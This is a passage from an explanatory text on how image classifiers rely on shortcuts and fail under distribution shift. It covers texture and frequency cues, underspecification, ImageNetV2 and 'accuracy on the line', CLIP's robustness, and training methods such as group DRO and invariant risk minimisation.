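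With this filter, a network trained on ten ImageNet categories still recognised 80% of zebras and 54% of container ships. The zebra filter also raised the share of other images labelled "zebra" from 0.2% to 12%. For container ships, the equivalent rate rose from 1.3% to 19%. These false alarms are more informative than the recognition rates because they suggest that the frequencies themselves trigger the label.

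Wang and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which one category occupied a single band of frequencies. Networks learned that category first, even when its band was the highest. Earlier research on curve fitting had found that networks learn low frequencies first, but in classification the order seems to depend on which frequencies distinguish a category.

New test images can fail to reveal such a shortcut if they contain the same cue. The researchers collected drawings, paintings and toys from related categories, with fishing vessels in place of container ships. The network recognised 43% of the fishing vessels, above its average of 37%, apparently because their textures are similar to those of container ships. The result for zebras is less convincing, because the network was counted as failing when it called only 3% of horses "zebra", even though horses are not zebras.

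### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the view, common at the time, that convolutional networks recognise an object by assembling edges into parts and parts into a shape. They used 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, chose it 22.1% of the time.

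Texture and shape normally indicate the same object in photographs, so the ordinary ImageNet test could not have exposed this difference. The test also required little information about shape. A modified network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, the network with small patches scored only 10.0%. A standard ResNet-50 trained on them classified 81% of the conflicting pictures by shape. It was also more robust to almost every kind of image distortion the researchers tested, but not to blurring.

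Shape can also be a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on repainted images, the zebra shortcut disappeared but a new one emerged for Siamese cats. The network recognised 98% of the cats from the crude outline left in filtered images, but it also labelled 55% of everything else "Siamese cat".

Later, in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes while preserving their local features, and concluded that networks miss the overall configuration that people are sensitive to. Networks and people still differ with transformers, a newer design that compares all parts of an image with one another. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested two transformers alongside ResNet-50 and still describes networks as more biased towards texture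 than people are.

The broadest comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. The versions included black silhouettes, textures without an outline, and images filled with many small copies of the object. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and people consistently did better when only the overall shape was available. Models trained on images together with text behaved much more like people overall, but lost this advantage when the test depended on global shape.

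Silhouettes are unlike the photographs networks learn from, so unfamiliarity could account for some of the errors. A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that unfamiliarity explains all of them. The researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses, and people still named the animals and objects easily. Most of the networks answered "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail", which are reasonable names for the crosses.

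### Underspecification

The mechanisms so far push training towards a particular rule, but sometimes the random starting weights determine which rule a model learns. In the linear example, if the spurious feature is ±1, like the core feature, every training example changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. On an image with the spurious feature flipped, the score in the correct direction is the core weight minus the spurious weight. The model therefore gets every flipped image right if its core weight started higher, and every one wrong if it started lower. After enough training, both models score 100% on any held-out test from the training distribution.

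Underspecification means that many models can have equal test scores but behave differently under shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained the same model repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. They then ran stress tests, which compared accuracy between subgroups, measured it on shifted data, or checked whether a specific edit to an input changed the answer. In every application, models with equivalent scores on the held-out test differed on the stress tests.

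A shortcut is a rule that one model uses, whereas underspecification concerns all the models that a training procedure might produce. Either can occur without much of the other. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may know things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, and changing the random seed would not help. But if two models differ only in their seed and one does much worse when the data shifts, the training data can't have forced the worse result.

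The two problems often occur together, and D'Amour and colleagues found that different seeds can produce models with different shortcuts. But agreement between seeds doesn't rule out a shortcut. With the spurious feature at ±3, gradient descent approaches the same rule from any starting point, so all the models fail when the feature flips.

### Data, network or optimiser

Researchers disagree about whether to blame shortcuts on the data, the network, or the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights). Most experiments vary one of these and hold the others fixed, which helps explain why there is evidence for all three.

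The best evidence that shortcuts depend on the training data is that Geirhos and colleagues raised the share of a ResNet-50's answers based on shape rather than texture from 22% to 81% by changing only its training images. Wang and colleagues also call frequency shortcuts data-driven. The frequencies they identified with a convolutional network were enough for a transformer, trained separately on the same ten categories, to recognise 92% of container ships. A theoretical paper, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on the training distribution, so relying on such a feature can improve the test score.

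But networks trained on the same data differ. On the pictures with conflicting cues, AlexNet, an older network, classified by shape 42.9% of the time, and VGG-16 only 17.2%. In the CelebA experiment, the researchers changed only the network's width. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex to a model than others. A spurious correlation in the data can't easily explain this harm.

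As for the optimiser, Soudry and colleagues stress that the largest-margin result is specific to gradient descent. The original example, with features of ±1 and ±3, shows how much this can matter. Coordinate descent adjusts one weight at a time, always the one that reduces the error fastest. Adam, a popular alternative, scales the step for each weight separately. If both weights start at zero and the result is rescaled so that training examples score 1, the three methods give:

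| Optimiser | Core weight | Spurious weight | Score after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Coordinate descent | 0 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Adam | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The optimiser changes the weights considerably, but all three classifiers get every flipped image wrong.

The most direct recent evidence that the optimiser affects reliance on shortcuts concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates made models rely less on spurious features across many networks, optimisers and datasets, including stars and moons, digits paired with photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. They link the effect to confident wrong answers on examples that contradict the spurious feature. This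 makes sense because a confident mistake produces a large error, so even a few of these examples can change the weights substantially.

That explanation requires some training examples to contradict the cue, as between 2.5% and 10% did in the artificial datasets. None do in the two-feature example, so gradient descent moves the weights in the same direction at every step, and a larger learning rate only moves them faster.

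## Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy on new data

A model can lose accuracy on new data and still be the best one available. Developers who choose between models by test score mainly need the ranking to stay the same on new data, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Some hold that a model with a higher score on the ordinary test will nearly always score higher on other data too. Others argue that the test ranking can be useless or even reversed. In the cows and camels example, the background rule scored ten points higher than the alternative on the held-out test but 35 points lower when backgrounds were random.

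### Cars in six collections

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to tell which of 12 image collections a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, which showed how much the collections differed. On pictures cropped to a car, from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Cars in Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

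They then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six. The scores are average precision, in percent.

| Trained on | Own test set | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |

On average, the score fell from 53.4% on a classifier's own test to 27.5% on tests from other datasets. The Caltech-101 classifier scored almost three times as high on its own test as the PASCAL classifier did on its own, but it scored lower than the PASCAL classifier on other datasets.

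Some of the difference in scores reflects how hard each test is. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the other collections, because people were easy to find in Caltech-101 and MSRC. Torralba and Efros suspected that the choice of pictures without the object also affected scores. When they tested detectors against such pictures pooled from all six collections, performance on three popular collections fell by about 20%.

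The gaps are large, but the models compared in the table differ in their training data, not their method. A developer choosing between two models trained on the same data needs to know whether the one with higher test accuracy will also be more accurate on new data. Finding out requires evaluating many models on a second test set.

### A second ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, and most ImageNet papers tuned their models on the same images they used to report results. If that had inflated the scores, the models would score lower on new images.

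For ImageNet, the team followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. For each category, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They showed these pictures in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who ticked every picture that contained the category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures so the team could estimate their selection frequencies too. For each category, the team drew ten new pictures with selection frequencies matching the originals, and removed mislabelled ones by hand. The resulting 10,000 images became known as ImageNetV2.

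| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

Every model lost accuracy. PNASNet's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. PNASNet went from first to third, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line described the ImageNet results well:

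new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, and each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting to the test set. The newest models came after the most rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have inflated their original scores the most and shrunk their lead over older models on new images. Sampling error is also far too small to explain the drop in accuracy, since the margin for 10,000 images is about two points even at 99.99% confidence.

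The experiment cannot rule out every effect of reusing the test set, because the results would look much the same if reuse had added an equal number of points to every model's drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues suggest that reuse may do little harm because the standard ways of training networks produce fairly similar models. If so, a decade of tuning explored far fewer distinct rules than one would expect from the number of papers.

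### How the pictures were chosen

If neither reuse nor chance explains the drop, the new images must differ from the old ones. Recht and colleagues tested this by drawing two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, with higher selection frequencies.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Mean selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
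| At least 70% of workers ticked it | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often ticked per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by up to 14 points between sets, about the same as the range among convolutional networks developed since AlexNet. They concluded that classifiers are very sensitive to small details of how people select the images.

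Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. Suppose workers tick a clear picture 90% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. If seven out of ten workers tick a picture, then by Bayes' rule it has a 66% chance of being clear if it came from ImageNet, but only 11% if it came from Flickr. Matching on the measured frequency therefore produces a harder test set. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained.

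If most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 came from pictures that were harder to recognise, the test is weaker evidence of brittleness than it first seemed. The evidence about ranking is unaffected, because the models' accuracies on the original and new tests lay close to a straight line for all three versions of ImageNetV2.

### Accuracy on the line

Measuring drops in accuracy in percentage points can mislead when one model is close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best network's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's did not quite double. The network looks far more robust in percentage points because its accuracy fell by 2.9 points and the other model's fell by 12.5.

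The probit transform avoids this problem by converting each accuracy to the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, both CIFAR-10 models lost about 0.45. The best network started from a higher score but was no more robust than the old method.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity across many kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to transformers, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, both on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that a straight line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

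| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories in ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New camera sites, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New camera sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

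Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it. For most of these shifts, a developer who knew only the in-distribution score could have closely predicted the out-of-distribution score, even though the two were far apart. The Ben-David bound doesn't allow such a prediction, because it only limits how far apart the two scores may be.

Test accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on new data in Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images where models must detect tumours at a hospital absent from training. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but making large random changes to the training images reduced it.

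Test accuracy also failed to predict accuracy on some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. With random noise added independently to every pixel, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93.

### Why a line appears

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such lines. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let Φ(s − τ) be the probability of a right answer, where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

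probit of accuracy = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A second test set has its own μ and σ, but these are the same for every classifier. Each classifier's position on the second scale is therefore a linear function of its position on the first. The model applies only if one number captures how good a classifier is and the same images are hard for all classifiers. Shortcuts violate these conditions. For example, a cow on sand is very hard for a classifier that uses the background rule, while a blurred cow on grass is easy.

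Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers on two bell-shaped clouds of data. The shift moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction, independent of the classifiers. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a given classifier uses, so the shift barely affects its answers. The departure from the line shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

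Miller and colleagues point out that the proof depends on that independence. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that breaks the linear relationship. A natural change could also break it, because replacing grass with sand moves a picture along the direction that a background classifier relies on.

### Accuracy on the wrong line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced downward-sloping lines, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. In their experiments, this required wrong labels in the training data, models that fitted all of those labels, and a spurious correlation that changed in the new data.

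In one experiment, networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour was correlated with the label, and the researchers deliberately made some labels wrong. They trained each network until it made no errors on the training set, then tested it on correctly labelled digits for which colour was a weaker clue. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher test accuracy were also more accurate on these new digits, but when many were wrong, they were less accurate.

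The researchers repeated this with over 400 models and satellite images of 30 kinds of object, making the region of the world a clue to the label. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5, models that fitted the training data perfectly tended to have lower accuracy on new data the higher their test accuracy was. Without label noise, higher test accuracy went with higher accuracy on new data, despite the spurious correlation between region and label. The trend was also upward, though weaker, among models that were trained on the noisy labels but did not fit them all, for example because the researchers stopped training early.

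Memorisation is the likely reason. The core features of a wrongly labelled image indicate the correct label, so a model can fit the wrong one only by using incidental details. Each detail may have little influence alone, but a shift that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can change the model's answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that, under certain conditions, the error after a shift grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. More training data can make this worse because it includes more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

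A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and stopping training early was enough to restore the usual trend. The experiments show that choosing a model for its higher test score can lead to worse accuracy on new data, but they give little evidence of how often this happens.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

A more damaging objection is that out-of-distribution accuracy can rise in a perfect line with in-distribution accuracy because the benchmark keeps the spurious correlation. Suppose a researcher tests the cow and camel classifiers on new farms where the background matches the animal in 90% of pictures instead of 95%. The background rule, which ignores the animal, scores 90%, and the shape rule still scores 85%. The background rule also scored higher on the held-out test, so better in-distribution accuracy appears to bring better out-of-distribution accuracy.

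Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Domain generalisation is the study of models that should work on distributions missing from their training data. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and shows that under those conditions accuracy on new data no longer rises with test accuracy. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the new data.

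Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked still showed a linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on new data. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticizes the satellite images in the WILDS collection, because the test images come from later years but were not chosen to reverse the correlations in the training data.

If a spurious correlation still holds in the test data, a training method that ignores it gives up useful information and scores lower. This would explain why ordinary training often does best on these benchmarks, despite the many methods researchers have proposed to resist spurious correlations.

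Rejecting every benchmark on which better models do better risks circular reasoning, because it rules out any evidence that shortcuts are harmless. Whether a benchmark is suitable depends on what it is for. For a farmer whose new fields match the animals 90% of the time, the upward line is a correct guide, but it is no evidence that the background rule would work after a larger change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen calls such benchmarks inappropriate in settings that include medical diagnosis and bias detection, but does not reject them for every use.

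A benchmark can lack a linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on new data and still be a poor test for shortcuts. Accuracies on Camelyon17 scattered widely, possibly in part because hospitals differ in staining and imaging or because many test images are nearly identical. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic. The chest X-ray experiment by Zech and colleagues is a clearer example because they controlled the correlation themselves, and models that scored higher at the two training hospitals scored lower in Indiana.

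### Failures hidden in an average

Even when models' average out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with their in-distribution accuracy, their accuracy on some groups of out-of-distribution examples may not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a program called OODSelect. The program takes a large set of models trained on the same data and a record of which test examples each model gets right. It gives every out-of-distribution example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the selected group, while keeping the group near a chosen size.

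For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on scans from four sources and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new scans, the correlation was 0.86. On a group of 55,000 of them it was −0.60. The largest groups with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | New examples | Largest such group |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
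| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camera-trap animals | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects drawn as sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

The trend on three quarters of the scans can contradict the trend on all of them. Suppose model A is right on 80% of in-distribution scans and model B on 90%. Both are then tested on 100 new patients. In a group of 77 of these patients, A gets 60 right and B gets 57. Among the other 23, A gets 8 right and B gets 20. Model B is more accurate overall, by 77 to 68, although it is slightly less accurate on the larger group.

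The example also shows that a negative correlation is easy to misread, because it gives the direction of a difference but not its size. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a news article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. "Worst" could mean a loss of four points, as for model B, or of forty.

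A program that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so to rule out an artefact of the search, the researchers chose the groups of examples using some models and measured the correlations on others. In a stricter test, the two sets of models came from different network families, which changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. Groups chosen at random still had the strong positive correlation. Groups of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting hard or mislabelled examples.

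These are good controls for the choice of models. The choice of examples is less well controlled, because the same scans were used for both the search and the final measurement. New patients with the same characteristics would be a better test, but those characteristics are hard to identify. The chosen X-rays differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race, in medical devices and in one category of disease of the lung lining, but none of these differences identifies the spurious cue. The preprint said that the positive trend is "often" an artefact of averaging, while the published abstract says only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

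### Effective robustness and CLIP

A training method could raise out-of-distribution accuracy just by making a model better overall. Researchers separate this from a gain in robustness by measuring effective robustness, which is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts from its in-distribution score. On ImageNetV2, the line from Recht and colleagues predicts 64.4% for a model that scores 76.2% on the original test. If that model scored 70% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness would be 5.6 points.

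CLIP was the first large exception to the line. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A developer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the picture. The team compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

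| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP's is nearly six points above it. The gap between the two models on ImageNet-A exaggerates the difference, because that test was built from photographs that a similar ResNet had misclassified.

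Part of CLIP's advantage comes from how researchers calculate effective robustness. ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet and CLIP was not, so if they score equally well on ImageNet, CLIP should be expected to do better on other datasets. Miller and colleagues found evidence on CIFAR-10 that models benefit from being tested on the dataset they were trained on. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. They still lost some, so the new pictures were probably harder as well. In the same comparison, CLIP was only slightly above the trend line for ordinary models.

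In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) predicted accuracy on new data from several in-distribution tests, including ones that resembled CLIP's training data. CLIP-like models showed smaller gains when measured this way.

Further training on the target dataset can also remove the advantage. Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's representations using ImageNet's labels, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted tests. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet returned to the ordinary line after further training on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images. Networks trained further on camera-trap photographs followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet had exposed them to a wider range of viewpoints.

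### What made CLIP different

CLIP differed from earlier models in its captions, its training method and the size and variety of its data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. Training on ImageNet pictures with their original captions gave no comparable gain in robustness, so the captions did not explain CLIP's robustness. They concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the training images.

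But a diverse collection from the web is also likely to contain pictures resembling those in the tests. If CLIP has seen thousands of sketches, sketches are not a new distribution for it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that standard benchmarks may be too easy for CLIP, possibly for this reason. The same problem affects Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' search for hidden failures. Zero-shot models that handle both images and text showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, even on the groups OODSelect chose. The researchers do not call this robustness, because the models may have trained on all of these public datasets or on none.

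In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed images from a web dataset until its closest matches to the test images were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set, then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches cannot fully explain CLIP's accuracy.

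In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles from the training data instead of close matches. They trained CLIP on natural photographs alone and tested it on drawings and other renditions. Much of its earlier performance depended on having been trained on examples of those styles. The two results are compatible because CLIP benefits greatly from training on sketches, but does not need a near copy of the particular sketch it is tested on. To that extent, diverse training data makes a model robust by including the kinds of data that would otherwise be unfamiliar. This helps when a user's inputs resemble something on the web, but it helps less when, for example, a hospital's images come from a new kind of scanner.

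Web data also contains spurious correlations. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs grouped by whether the background is usual for the animal. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy on unusual backgrounds, and models trained on ImageNet lost less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because the researchers used a CLIP model's errors to decide which backgrounds to include. Even so, the results contradict the idea that CLIP is more robust to every kind of shift, since a model can be far above the line on sketches and still rely on backgrounds to recognise animals.

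### Tests built for models trained on the web

Older robustness tests blurred ImageNet pictures or saved them at low quality, but both flaws are common in pictures on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore created LAION-C, a test with six kinds of artificial distortion designed to be rare even in web-scale data. The distortions were difficult for many current models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini. People had outperformed models in earlier comparisons of this kind, but on LAION-C the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

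That result does not hold on every kind of test. In the later comparison by Kato, He and colleagues, people still outperformed the models when overall shape was the only clue.

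## Training methods meant to hold up under shift

Researchers have proposed many training methods to stop models from relying on shortcuts. But if the core feature and a spurious feature agree on every training example, no method can determine from those examples which one the developer wants the model to use.

### What the training data cannot settle

In the earlier two-feature example, shape and background each separate the cows from the camels perfectly. The label could depend on either one, and the training data would look the same, however many images were collected from the same source. A training method would therefore produce the same classifier in both cases. When shape and background disagree, any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a classifier that scores 90% on such images in one case scores 10% in the other.

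A training method can make a model hold up under shift only by adding information, such as a record of each picture's background, or an assumption, such as that shape defines an animal. Ordinary training also builds in an assumption, because it tends to favour simple or large-scale features, but nobody chose that assumption for recognising animals.

Most real datasets contain exceptions, such as a few cows on sand. These show that the two features differ, but not which one will stay reliable on other data. In the original cow and camel example, the exceptions even suggest relying on the wrong feature, because the background predicts the label more accurately in the training data.

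### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adds a label saying which subgroup each training example belongs to. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the examples. Group DRO instead solves

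minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g(θ) is its average loss on group g. The method assumes that future data will be some mixture of the same groups. A model's loss on a mixture can't exceed its loss on the worst group, so a low maximum protects against every mixture.

In the cow and camel example, with error rate as the loss, the background rule has a worst-group loss of 100% and the shape rule has one of 15%. Group DRO therefore picks the shape rule, while ordinary training picks the background rule.

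The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups the model does badly on gradually gain influence.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for these experiments by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed water birds on land.

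At first, group DRO helped less than the researchers had hoped. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves the method with nothing to minimise. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO. The researchers therefore stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, by ending training early or penalising large weights (10,000 times more heavily than usual, for Waterbirds). They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. A group a hundred times smaller gets ten times the addition, which compensates for the tendency of small groups to do worse on new data than in training.

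| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, heavy penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, heavy penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, heavy penalty and group-size term | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty does harm on its own. An ordinary network that can't fit everything gives up on the rare group first.

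On images, most of the benefit of group DRO seems to come from having group labels at all. In a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with every group sampled equally often, and 91.4% with group DRO. The figures for CelebA were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Weighting the groups failed in the CelebA experiment described earlier, but those networks could memorise the exceptions. Equal sampling did not help on MultiNLI, a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It scored 64.8%, slightly worse than the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

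Somebody has to record the background of every training image, and has to suspect the background in the first place.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs less specific labels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues ask the developer only to record which environment each example came from, such as a country, hospital or year. They assume that the core feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment, while spurious correlations vary. Developers usually destroy the information about environments by shuffling their data, as the creators of MNIST did when they mixed the digits of different writers.

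Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of pictures from Spain and 90% of pictures from Kenya, while the shape detector is right 85% of the time in both. Grass then favours "cow" by odds of 4 to 1 in Spain and 9 to 1 in Kenya, so no single way of using the background is best in both countries. Shape can be used the same way in both because its odds stay at 85 to 15.

IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It then solves

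minimise over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over environments e

subject to: for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower R_e

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The loss has to score probabilities and not just right and wrong answers. Otherwise "cow if there is grass" would be the best use of the background in both countries, and the constraint would allow it.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean training a new classifier for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They multiply the model's output by a dummy number, fixed at 1, and penalise the model if changing that number would reduce the loss in any environment:

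minimise over Φ: Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e at w = 1)² ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that treated grass as 6-to-1 evidence of a cow would be overconfident in Spain and underconfident in Kenya, so both slopes would differ from zero.

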